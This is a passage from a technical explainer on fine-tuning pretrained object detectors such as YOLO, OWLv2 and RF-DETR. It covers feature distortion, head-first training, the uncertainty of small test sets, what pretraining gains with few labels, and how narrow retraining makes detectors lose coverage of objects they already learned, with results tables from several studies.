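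A team can retrain its detector with several random seeds, run all the copies on unlabelled images from the new site and count how often they disagree. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs of the same categories in unusual settings. Frequent disagreement is a warning, since at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that the detector is reliable, because all the copies may have learned to look for the ink.

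### How a new head can distort good features

The choice among equally good models isn't entirely random. Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce models that do worse on unfamiliar images, and that the problem starts with the new head. When a user retrains a COCO detector to find three kinds of weed, the layer that scores the classes starts with random weights, so its first outputs are mostly wrong. Training passes these large errors back through the head and changes the backbone to reduce them, even though the backbone's features may already have been fine.

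To analyse this mathematically, Kumar and colleagues use a network with only two layers:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Here x is the image written as a list of numbers, the matrix B is the backbone, which turns the image into features, and v is the head, which combines the features into one output. For a training image with correct output y, the loss is (vᵀBx − y)². Its gradient with respect to B, which determines how training changes the backbone, is:

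2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

The term in brackets is the current error, so a bad head can cause large changes. The factor xᵀ means B changes only along the direction of the training image. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training image, then xᵀu = 0 for all of them, and the features Bu do not change.

A small dataset leaves many such directions. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels is a point in a space of 1,228,800 dimensions, and 100 training images span at most 100 independent directions in that space.

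An example with two numbers per image shows why changing only some features causes errors. The first number measures how strongly a fruit shows up in daylight, and the second measures how strongly it shows up under lamps. A daytime image is (1, 0), a night-time image is (0, 1), and the correct output for both is 1. The pretrained backbone computes one feature, the sum of the two numbers, so B = (1, 1). A head of v = 1 then gives the correct output for both images.

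Now train on the daytime image alone. Training adjusts v and the first entry of B, called b₁ here, until v × b₁ = 1. The second entry stays at 1, so the output at night is simply v. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² stays constant throughout, which makes it possible to calculate where training ends:

| Head at the start | Final head v | Final b₁ | Output by day | Output at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
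| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three models are perfect on daytime images, so they would get the same score on a daytime test. Only the model whose head was right from the start is also correct at night. In the other two, the head has adapted to a changed daytime feature and no longer fits the night-time feature, which has not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

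They prove a general version for the two-layer network. If the pretrained features are perfect and the new images include directions outside the training data, training only the head gives no out-of-domain error, except in special cases where the training data are too poorly aligned with the features. Fine-tuning the whole network, starting from a random head, gives some out-of-domain error throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it.

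### Training the head first

To avoid this, the user first freezes the backbone and trains only the head, then unfreezes the backbone and trains the whole model. In the example, the first stage moves v to 1, which brings the error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. In a real detector, some error remains after the first stage, but the backbone no longer changes to compensate for a random head.

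Kumar and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with ten distribution shifts. The table gives the average accuracies and three individual results, in per cent:

| | Everything at once | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-domain, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
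| Satellite images, trained on North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a test set made to resemble the training data closely | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

On the familiar images, fine-tuning everything at once did better than training the head alone, but on the unfamiliar images it did worse on average. Training the head first had the best average on both. Most of the gap between the first two methods on unfamiliar images comes from three of the ten shifts, all of which involve large changes, such as from sketches to photographs. The satellite test is closer to a farmer using a detector in another region, and there training the head first gained about five points.

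The team also checked whether fine-tuning had gone on too long. They chose the stopping point using the out-of-domain test images, which a user normally couldn't do. The average for fine-tuning everything at once rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for training only the head.

How much preserving features helps depends on their quality. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning the whole model reached 71% accuracy on unfamiliar animal images, while training only the head reached 66%. The smallest training set had about 20,000 images, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is with 200.

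### What later work confirmed and what it qualified

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to more complex networks. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's output as changing linearly with small changes in its weights. With this approximation, they confirmed that a more accurate head reduces changes to the features. They found a second reason why head-first training works. The head's weights grow during the first stage, so a smaller change in the features is enough to produce the required change in the output.

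This growth can make the model overconfident, so that a score of 0.9 no longer means a 90% chance of being right. Tomihari and Sato correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They ran their experiments on language models, but someone who retrains a detector in two stages should also check that the old confidence threshold still works.

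Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on one of six kinds of picture, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They tested it on the others. Training only the head gave the lowest out-of-domain accuracy, 61%, and fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest, 73%. Five methods that adjust small parts of the network came close to full fine-tuning.

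This is the opposite of the result for sketches in the table above. Both teams used pictures from DomainNet, but their networks, pretraining data and training pictures differed. The features in the later study may have suited drawings less well, and the theory allows full fine-tuning to win in that case. Li and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training, but a user would need labelled images from the new setting to identify that peak. None of their seven methods trained the head first, so their result is evidence against keeping the backbone frozen but not against head-first training.

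Head-first training is worth trying for a team with a small dataset because it takes little extra computation. Even with both sets of experiments, the team would still need to test a method on images from somewhere else before choosing it.

### Where real detectors depart from the theory

The clearest difference from the two-layer model is that a real network isn't linear. A YOLO backbone applies the same small filters across every image, so changing a filter to suit daytime images also changes the features of night-time ones. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of animal photographs, the features of familiar images moved by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts the smaller change for unfamiliar images, but in the two-layer model, features in directions outside the training data don't change at all.

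A detector's head is also more complicated than v because it predicts boxes as well as classes. The box layers can keep what they learned from COCO when the classes change. Some detectors don't need a randomly initialised head. OWLv2, one of the four detectors in the study by Bui and colleagues, recognises objects from written names, so a user can change the classes by changing the text.

Freezing may not work as expected either. Many backbones contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using running averages of their mean and spread. Unless the user switches this off, the software may keep updating the averages during training even when all the weights are frozen. Bui and colleagues discovered that their own code was still changing every batch normalisation average in the backbone during their experiments with frozen layers. After fixing this fault, they found that the best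 number of layers to freeze depends on the detector's design.

The theory also assumes no concept shift and pretrained features that suit the new task. Features learned from COCO may suit lidar or ultrasound images poorly, and preserving them would then have little value.

None of these differences affects the argument about test error and error in use, which doesn't depend on how the network works.

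### How little a small test set can measure

Even if the images in use come from exactly the same source as the test images, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of a detector's accuracy. Suppose a team tests a detector on 20 objects and it finds 18, or 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true detection rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result:

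(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is about 70% to 97%. The detector might miss anywhere from one object in 33 to nearly one in three. If it had found 180 of 200 objects, the range would be 85% to 93%.

Choosing the best of several detectors makes a small test even less reliable. A detector that really finds 80% of objects has about a 21% chance of finding at least 18 out of 20. If a team trains ten such detectors and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will find 18 or more. The team could easily select that one and report a detection rate of at least 90%. In practice, the detectors would make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. Even so, the safest way to check the selected detector is to test it on new images.

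Video seems to solve the shortage of images, because a short recording contains thousands of frames. Suppose a test set has 2,000 frames from 10 clips of 200 frames each. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a cow in one will probably miss it in the next. If the correlation between the results for any two frames of a clip is 0.5, the uncertainty depends on the design effect, the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average:

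design effect = 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.5 = 100.5

effective number of images = 2,000 / 100.5 ≈ 20

The 2,000 frames therefore carry about as much information as 20 independent images. If the detector is right in 90% of them, a calculation that treats every frame as independent gives a range of 89% to 91%, but the real uncertainty is closer to the 70% to 97% calculated for 20 objects. Doubling the number of frames per clip would leave the effective number of images at about 20, but filming 10 more clips would double it. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a team can estimate the real value by comparing results within and between clips. This uncertainty remains even when the training set contains no frames from the test clips. If it does contain some, the score may also be too high, and audits of test sets have measured this effect.

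A precise estimate can still mislead if the object is rarer in use than in the test set. This is label shift, as in the example of the cracked tiles. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 90% of frames that contain a person and in 1% of frames that don't. The table shows what happens in 100,000 frames:

| Frames with a person | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
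| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but one row has many more empty frames in which it can raise a false alarm. A team that tests on footage with a person in every tenth frame would expect nearly all alarms to be real. At a quiet entrance, so many would be false that a guard would soon learn to ignore them.

Unlike the error on unfamiliar images, the team can predict this problem before installing anything. If it knows roughly how often people appear at the entrance, it can calculate the share of correct alarms from the two error rates. For half the alarms to be correct when 0.1% of frames contain a person, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the team would need about 3,300 independent empty frames with no false alarms. A fixed camera records that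 many frames in a few minutes, but they are almost identical, so the team would need footage from many different days.

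## Experiments on the benefit: what pretraining saves when labels are few

An experimenter can measure the benefit of pretraining by training the same detector twice on the same small dataset, first from pretrained weights and then from random ones ("from scratch"), and subtracting the second test score from the first. A high score after fine-tuning isn't enough to show a benefit, because the detector might have done nearly as well from scratch.

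### The same YOLO with and without COCO weights

Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) made this comparison in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, using YOLO11 on three datasets, each with a single class of object. They put about 70% of the images in the training set and 15% in the test set.

| | Pedestrians | Traffic signs | Potted plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes | A university project | COCO |
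| Images in total | 2,195 | 2,568 | 2,568 |
| Training images (approximate) | 1,540 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Objects per image | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Boxes that cover less than 1% of the image | 68% | 9% | 37% |

Each run lasted up to 600 epochs (passes through the training images) and stopped early if the validation score didn't improve for 50 epochs, so the detectors trained from scratch had plenty of time to learn.

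The team also tested whether synthetic images could make up for a shortage of real ones. They added images from six generators in seven amounts, from 10% to 150% of the number of real training images. The table gives the mAP50-95 on real test images. The "best mix" is the highest score among the 42 combinations of generator and amount.

| | Pedestrians | Traffic signs | Potted plants |
|---|---|---|---|
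| From scratch, real images only | 45.6 | 93.0 | 16.0 |
| From scratch, best mix | 49.1 | 94.3 | 20.9 |
| COCO weights, real images only | 64.3 | 99.5 | 49.2 |
| COCO weights, best mix | 65.2 | 99.5 | 49.8 |

COCO weights raised the score by 18.7 points for pedestrians, 33.2 for potted plants and 6.5 for traffic signs, where there was little room for improvement. Synthetic images closed only 15% to 21% of these gaps, and even those figures overstate the benefit because they use the best of 42 test scores, which is partly luck. When Marian and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons with three random seeds each, the small gain from synthetic images for pedestrians with COCO weights disappeared, and the one for potted plants became an average loss of 0.8 points. The gain for traffic signs when training from scratch remained, at 1.3 points.

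The labels for the synthetic images also depended on pretraining. The team labeled the images with a COCO-pretrained YOLO11 fine-tuned on the real images, then corrected its boxes by hand. Someone without a pretrained detector would have had to draw all the boxes.

The result for potted plants probably exaggerates the benefit because the plant images come from COCO itself. Standard COCO weights are trained on about 118,000 images, and only about 5,000 others have public labels, so most of the plant test images were probably in the pretraining data, which is a form of leakage. The pedestrian result is more trustworthy because Cityscapes is a separate collection, but COCO does include a "person" class. It has no class for leaf disease, so the benefit could be smaller for a grower who wants to detect one.

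### One hundred small datasets

Three datasets are too few to show how much results vary between fields. Roboflow, a company that makes computer vision software, hosts a public website where users share labelled datasets. Ciaglia, Zuppichini and colleagues selected 100 of these datasets for *Roboflow 100* (2022). The selection has 805 classes and 224,714 images, which range from X-rays and microscope slides to video games. They fine-tuned two YOLO models on each dataset for 100 epochs. They also tested GLIP, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, without retraining it.

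The smaller model, YOLOv5s, reached an average mAP50 of 69.4 over the seven image categories, ranging from 56.0 for underwater scenes to 85.9 for video games. GLIP averaged 11.2 on mAP50-95, a stricter measure, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. It scored only 1.9 on underwater scenes and 2.4 on documents. But GLIP scored 46.6 on COCO by the same measure, so most of its ability didn't carry over to these more specialised images.

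The larger model, YOLOv7, did better than YOLOv5s on COCO but worse on average across the 100 datasets. Results on single datasets were erratic. On one aerial dataset with 318 training images, YOLOv5s scored 99.3 and YOLOv7 scored 53.9, while on another with 673, YOLOv5s scored 51.3 and YOLOv7 scored 79.1. Ciaglia and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset and didn't investigate the causes.

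A later benchmark, RF100-VL, is better suited to the question of how many labels a user needs. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, again chose 100 datasets from the website, this time leaving out those with common classes. They checked the labels and redrew many of them. The benchmark has 164,149 images and 564 classes, and the team tested detectors with four amounts of training data:

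- no retraining
- ten labelled objects per class, or about 56 per dataset on average
- a random 10% of the training images, which comes to fewer than 165 per dataset on average
- all the training images

The table gives the mAP50-95. GroundingDINO, like GLIP, finds objects named in a text prompt, and its developers pretrained it on much more varied data than COCO.

| | GroundingDINO, no retraining | GroundingDINO, 10 objects per class | YOLOv8s, 10 objects per class | YOLOv8s, 10% of images | YOLOv8s, all images |
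|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 | 15.8 | 36.4 | 51.8 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 | 25.9 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 64.7 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 31.1 | 49.2 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 38.0 | 51.2 |
| Other | 18.1 | 32.6 | 22.3 | 40.9 | 55.9 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 33.3 | 23.4 | 41.3 | 56.2 |

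The 10% subset, with roughly a hundred training images, is closest to what a small team would have. YOLOv8s scored 41.3 with this subset, 73% of the 56.2 it reached with ten times as many images. Using the subset saves labeling work, but the gap in score is large, and a team that needs tight boxes or few missed objects may have to label the rest.

Aerial images gained the least from a few examples. Training on ten objects per class raised GroundingDINO's score by 10 points on aerial images, compared with 27 on industrial images. Small objects may be one reason, since Ciaglia and colleagues found that aerial datasets tended to have smaller boxes. Medical images had the lowest scores at every level of training, but the gap was much narrower when all the images were used. A medical team can therefore expect to need more labels than a factory, but can still expect to succeed.

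Robicheaux and colleagues had to change the training method for the YOLO results with ten objects per class. An image chosen for its labelled screws may also contain unlabelled bolts, and normal training would penalise the detector for finding them. The modified method treats a missing label as evidence that an object is absent only for classes that the annotators had labelled completely in that image. This raised the average for YOLOv8s from 20.7 to 23.4. Users who label only some of the objects in their images face the same problem.

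They also trained YOLOv8s ten times on each dataset with different random seeds. The standard deviation was about 2.4 points for a typical dataset and 0.3 for the average over all 100. A user who tries two settings on one dataset and sees a difference of two points can't tell whether the change helped.

Model size made little difference on RF100-VL. The medium YOLOv8 scores 12.9 points higher than the smallest version on COCO, but it scored only 1.5 points higher after training on all the images in RF100-VL. The fastest version may therefore be good enough for many small projects.

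Neither benchmark includes detectors trained from scratch, so the scores show how much extra labels improve a pretrained model but not how much the pretraining itself contributed. With ten objects per class, GroundingDINO scored about 10 points higher than YOLOv8s. This suggests that broader pretraining helps, but GroundingDINO's network is also larger and has a different design. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 50.1, compared with 33.3 for GroundingDINO with the same few examples. The team's detector was pretrained partly on five million web images, but the team also used several other techniques, and some of the benchmark's images could have been among the five million because Roboflow's datasets are public.

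Comparing scores across studies also requires care. Robicheaux and colleagues found that YOLOv8s scored 59.2 with Ultralytics' software but 56.2 with the standard COCO software, apparently because the two calculate the area under the precision-recall curve differently. Marian and colleagues used Ultralytics' software throughout, so their scores can still be compared with one another.

### How many images make pretraining unnecessary

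For several years, most researchers assumed that a good detector needed pretraining on ImageNet. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested this by training Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on COCO with and without ImageNet weights. The table shows the best mAP50-95 for different numbers of training images.

| COCO training images | ImageNet weights | From scratch |
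|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pretraining made no difference to the final score with 10,000 images or more, but nearly tripled it with 1,000. The team had chosen training settings to suit the pretrained detector, which put the one trained from scratch at a disadvantage. After a separate search for better settings, the detector trained from scratch still scored only 5.4.

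Pretraining saved time even on the full dataset. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. The detector trained from scratch needed about three times as many steps to catch up. With 10,000 images, the pretrained model reached its best score after 60,000 steps, compared with 220,000 from scratch. People who download the weights save this time because someone else has already done the pretraining. He et al. point out that ImageNet pretraining typically means 100 passes through 1.28 million images. That is 128 million image views, compared with about 8.6 million for 540,000 steps of training from scratch on COCO.

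The number of images isn't the only thing that matters. On PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with about 15,000 training images, the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the one trained from scratch only 77.6, even with eight times as many steps. He and colleagues suspect that the reason is the smaller number of objects, about 2.3 per image compared with 7 in COCO. A rough count supports this:

- 3,500 COCO images contain about 24,500 objects, and pretraining helped
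- 15,000 VOC images contain about 34,500 objects, and pretraining helped
- 10,000 COCO images contain about 70,000 objects, and pretraining made no difference

By this count, the pedestrian dataset of Marian and colleagues, with about 7,800 objects for training, is well within the range where pretraining should help, as is almost any dataset that a small team can label by hand. The threshold probably also depends on the number of classes and how varied the images are, so these figures are only a rough guide.

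However, these results come from pretraining on ImageNet, whose labels name what is in a photograph but not where it is. He and colleagues found that the ImageNet weights helped least where exact positions mattered. For locating body joints, models trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones without extra training steps. YOLO's COCO weights come from training on boxes, so they may be more useful than ImageNet weights for placing boxes accurately.

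### Medical images

ImageNet consists of everyday colour photographs, which look very different from medical scans. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether weights pretrained on ImageNet are still useful for classifying photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The table shows the retina results for ResNet-50 as AUC in per cent, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. D'Amour and colleagues also used ResNet-50 in their experiments on random seeds.

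| Retina training images | ImageNet weights | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| 10,000 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| 100,000 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| About 250,000 | 96.7 | 96.4 |

On the full dataset the benefit was tiny, and on chest X-rays it was positive for some diseases and negative for others. Researchers often cite the study for this result. But with 5,000 images, ImageNet weights reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.8% to 5.4%, a difference that might well matter to a clinic. A much smaller network trained from scratch on the same images ordered 6.4% of pairs wrongly, so ResNet-50's size explains part of its higher error without pretraining.

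Raghu and colleagues also found that some of the benefit comes from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than from the features. They replaced each layer's pretrained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, which keeps the scale but destroys the features. With 10,000 images, this reached 94.4%, about three quarters of the way from the result with ordinary random weights to the result with pretrained ones. When they copied only some of the pretrained layers, copying the earliest ones, which respond to simple patterns, sped up training the most.

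Later work has mostly refined these findings. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) describes the evidence for medical images as inconsistent, with good results on colour images but a poor match between ImageNet features and greyscale ones. For satellite and aerial images, *Do we still need ImageNet pre-training in remote sensing scene classification?* (2021) reports that ImageNet weights alone were losing their advantage, but that a second round of pretraining on images from the same field brought further gains. Pretraining methods that need no labels did at least as well as those that use them, so a team with thousands of unlabelled drone photographs could benefit from this second round. The remote sensing experiments, like those of Raghu and colleagues, involved classifying whole images, so the same numbers may not apply to drawing boxes around tumours or vehicles.

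### What BlazePose saves in computing

Reuse can also save computing power when the tool runs. Bazarevsky and colleagues compared BlazePose on one core of a Pixel 2 phone with OpenPose on a 20-core desktop processor. They measured accuracy as the percentage of correct landmarks on two sets of 1,000 images.

| | Frames per second | Everyday poses | Yoga and fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPose, desktop | 0.41 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
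| BlazePose Full, phone | 10 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| BlazePose Lite, phone | 31 | 79.6 | 77.6 |

The claim that BlazePose is 25 to 75 times faster than OpenPose comes from these frame rates, but the two ends of that range belong to different models. The version that is about 25 times faster roughly matches OpenPose's accuracy, but it runs at 10 frames per second on that processor, so it would have to skip two out of three frames of ordinary video. The version that is 75 times faster has a share of correct landmarks 6 to 8 percentage points lower.

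BlazePose is fast partly because it outputs coordinates directly. Many pose networks instead output a heatmap for each joint, a grid that shows how likely the joint is to be at each position in the image. BlazePose uses heatmaps during training to help the network learn, but the developers then remove the layers that produce them. It also handles only one person at a time, whereas OpenPose can find several. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenPose both for this reason and because people usually run it on a graphics card.

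OpenPose is also pretrained, so BlazePose is faster because of its design, not because of pretraining. The speed still matters a great deal to users, because an app that runs on the phone needs no server and doesn't have to send video of the person anywhere. The accuracy figures are less certain to carry over to other movements, since BlazePose Full did better than OpenPose only on yoga and fitness poses, and many of BlazePose's training images showed people exercising.

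### Gains on familiar images

Nearly all of the gains from pretraining were measured on in-domain tests. Marian and colleagues split each of their collections into training and test images, and the Roboflow benchmarks test each detector on images from the dataset it was trained on. Raghu and colleagues kept each patient's images on the same side of the split, which prevents one kind of leakage, but the test patients still came from the same source as the training patients.

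Pretraining may therefore help more or less at a new site than it does in-domain. A pretrained detector starts with features learned from a wide variety of scenes, which might increase its advantage in an unfamiliar place. But Kumar and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, which could shrink the advantage even when the in-domain score is excellent.

The comparisons also don't include the smallest datasets. He and colleagues went down to 1,000 training images, Marian and colleagues used at least 1,500, and Raghu and colleagues used 5,000. The trend strongly suggests that someone with 200 images should start from pretrained weights, but the size of the benefit with so few images is an extrapolation. Testing the pedestrian detectors in another city would take fairly little work, because both versions already exist. A few hundred labelled street scenes from that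 city would show whether the 18.7-point lead holds.

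## Experiments on the cost: what a detector loses when it is retrained narrowly

Fine-tuning can make a detector better at a new task while damaging abilities it gained from COCO. The comparisons with training from scratch couldn't show this forgetting, because they tested each detector only on the kinds of object it had just been trained to find. Measuring the loss requires running the same detector on ordinary photographs before and after retraining.

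### Measuring boxes without names

A COCO detector retrained on 22 new classes usually can't label a dog any more. Bui and colleagues asked whether it still puts a box around the dog. A robot can avoid a dog without identifying it, as long as it detects that something is in its path.

They measured this with a quantity called coverage. For each photograph, they took the K boxes that the detector ranked highest and ignored the class names. An object counts as covered if at least one of these boxes overlaps its true box well enough:

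coverage = (objects whose best box among the top K has IoU ≥ τ) / (all objects counted)

They set K to 300 and used two values of τ, 0.5 and 0.7. After leaving out boxes smaller than 1,024 square pixels and every class that appeared in one of the new label sets, they had 21,861 objects from 4,877 COCO validation photographs, or about 4.5 per photograph. The test is lenient because it allows 300 boxes to cover four or five objects. It also uses the boxes before NMS and applies no confidence threshold, so a user would not necessarily see a covered object marked on the screen.

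The team tested four detectors:

- Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector
- YOLOX, a member of the YOLO family from 2021
- RF-DETR, a transformer that outputs 300 candidates per image
- OWLv2, which finds objects from written names

YOLOX is the only YOLO model of the four. Unlike YOLO26, it gives each candidate a separate score for containing any object, so its figures may not apply exactly to newer YOLO versions.

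The three retraining sets each had 247 images, 185 for training and 62 for validation. The first showed 22 kinds of object on a table, filmed from a robot arm. The second had 22 classes of car parts and damage, and the third had three kinds of blood cell. The team repeated the main experiments with five random seeds.

### What four detectors lost

All four detectors covered fewer of the 21,861 objects after retraining. The table gives average coverage in per cent when the team retrained every layer, and the loss at the stricter threshold in percentage points.

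| Detector | Retrained on | Before, IoU 0.5 | After, IoU 0.5 | Loss at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 95.1 | 85.1 | 17.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cars | 95.1 | 78.7 | 30.1 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 92.1 | 82.3 | 12.9 |
| YOLOX | Cars | 92.1 | 74.1 | 23.8 |
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 98.5 | 97.2 | 5.1 |
| RF-DETR | Cars | 98.5 | 92.6 | 12.0 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 98.0 | 78.0 | 52.2 |

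OWLv2 lost the most in this table. At IoU 0.5 its coverage fell from 97.96% to 78.00%, so the number of objects without a box rose from about 450 to about 4,800. At IoU 0.7 its coverage fell from 90.06% to 37.82%. The same retraining raised its mAP on the tabletop images from 63.8 to 79.8, so a team that tested only on those images would have seen a clear improvement. The largest drop in coverage in the study was 63.35 points at IoU 0.7, for YOLOX after retraining on blood cells.

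Much of the loss at IoU 0.5 comes from the ranking. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidates per image, and when Bui and colleagues counted all of them instead of the top 300, the loss shrank from 10.5 to 0.8 points after tabletop retraining and from 17.8 to 2.4 after car retraining. The detector still produced a box around the dog but ranked it below 300th place. No ordinary program uses candidates ranked that low, so for practical purposes the box is lost. At IoU 0.7, a third to a half of the loss remained even with all 8,400 candidates, because the boxes had moved.

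This also helps explain why RF-DETR seems so robust. It has only 300 candidates, so none can drop out of the top 300. RF-DETR did much worse on small objects, which the main test leaves out. One RF-DETR model lost only 1.7 points on the larger objects but 13.1 on those below 256 square pixels (16 by 16 pixels).

Retraining on images that contain unlabelled objects teaches the detector to treat those objects as background, but this explains only a small part of the loss. Robicheaux and colleagues had to adjust their training method for a similar reason. To measure the effect, Bui and colleagues retrained YOLOX and Faster R-CNN again and skipped the background penalty wherever the original detector was fairly sure there was an object. This recovered 4.6% to 15.7% of the loss at IoU 0.5. Extending the rule to a later stage of Faster R-CNN raised the figure to about 20%.

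Retraining made the detectors worse at finding objects they had already learned. On LVIS, a dataset with many more categories than COCO, coverage fell by 2.8 to 9.3 points for the 61 categories that correspond to COCO classes. It rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points for 691 other categories that the detectors had never learned. A benchmark made up mostly of unusual objects could therefore make retraining look harmless.

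These coverage figures all come from one group's preprint, published in September 2026. The direction of the effect looks reliable within the study, since coverage also fell in every comparison on two other collections of photographs, Pascal VOC and OpenImages. The size of the effect is much less certain, because nearly all the experiments started from one set of pretrained weights per detector, and a larger YOLOX with its own weights lost less. The study also can't show which property of the new images causes a large loss, because its three small datasets differ in so many ways. A language model wrote most of the analysis code, including the scripts that check the paper's numbers, although the group also worked out the tables by hand. Another team should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on the exact values.

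### Losing the name and keeping the box

Because OWLv2 takes its class names as text, Bui and colleagues could still prompt it to find a dog after retraining it on tabletop objects. Its average precision on the 21,861 objects fell by 87%, from 55.64 to 7.17, while its coverage at IoU 0.5 fell by only a fifth. The detector still put boxes around most of these objects, but it had largely lost the ability to label them correctly.

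Some of the gap arises because average precision is the stricter measure. It also falls when the detector ranks correct boxes below false alarms, while coverage allows 300 attempts per photograph. But average precision fell more than coverage however many layers the group retrained. When they trained only the head, OWLv2 lost about 8% of its average precision and almost no coverage. This part of the study used only one detector and one set of images.

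*Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for the finding. The team trained Faster R-CNN on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC in four stages of five classes each, then checked which part of the network had forgotten the first five. The part that proposes regions had barely changed. When the team gave the first-stage detector the regions proposed by the final network, its mAP on the first five classes fell only from 77.4 to 76.1. The part that adjusts the boxes also forgot little, and nearly all the forgetting was in the classifier.

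This result is compatible with the losses of 10 and 16 points that Bui and colleagues found for boxes from the same type of detector, because the experiments differed in two ways. First, all of Wu's images came from the same collection, so the new images looked like the old ones, and the team used the detector's own earlier predictions as labels for the old classes. A user who retrains on close-ups of car doors uses neither similar images nor such labels. Second, Wu and colleagues counted 1,000 proposed regions per image. When Bui and colleagues raised their own limit for Faster R-CNN from 300 to 3,000, about 70% of the loss at IoU 0.5 disappeared. A user who changes both the classes and the type of image should expect losses closer to those of Bui and colleagues.

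### Equal scores, unequal coverage

As with the unlabelled forklift, no score computed from test images labelled only for the 22 new classes can show this loss. Bui and colleagues compared two versions of YOLOX that both reached an mAP of 18.16 on the car images. At IoU 0.7, the first covered 61.13% of the other objects and the second covered 72.50%. They trained the first with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The second's figures come from a curve of models made by mixing pretrained and fine-tuned weights, read off where the mAP was the same. This 11.37-point gap was the widest they found. Among five ordinary retraining runs that differed only in the random seed, coverage varied by just 2.25 points, though the run with the highest mAP had the lowest coverage.

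A higher in-domain score can even go with lower coverage. The group compared pairs of YOLOX models retrained with different numbers of layers, and the model with the higher in-domain mAP also had the higher coverage in only 12% to 21% of pairs. Training more layers improved the fit to the new images but did more damage elsewhere. For RF-DETR, mAP and coverage were almost unrelated.

A user can easily measure the loss, without labelling anything, by running the detector on COCO's public validation photographs before and after retraining and comparing the coverage.

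### From roads to taxiways

Forgetting can be much more severe when the new images look very different. Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, studied a network that finds lane markings. They first trained it on CULane, a collection of 88,000 road images, and then retrained it either on CurveLanes, which has more curved roads, or on 3,500 images of airport taxiways. The table shows how well it did on the original roads and on the new images, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

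F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Layers retrained | Original roads, after curved roads | Curved roads | Original roads, after taxiways | Taxiways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 |
| Biases in the head only | 78.4 | 71.6 | 19.3 | 17.4 |
| Head | 73.3 | 77.1 | 2.0 | 77.8 |
| Head and neck | 70.8 | 78.6 | 0.6 | 82.1 |
| Head, neck and end of backbone | 70.2 | 81.0 | 16.6 | 93.7 |
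| Everything | 68.7 | 81.5 | 3.1 | 94.8 |

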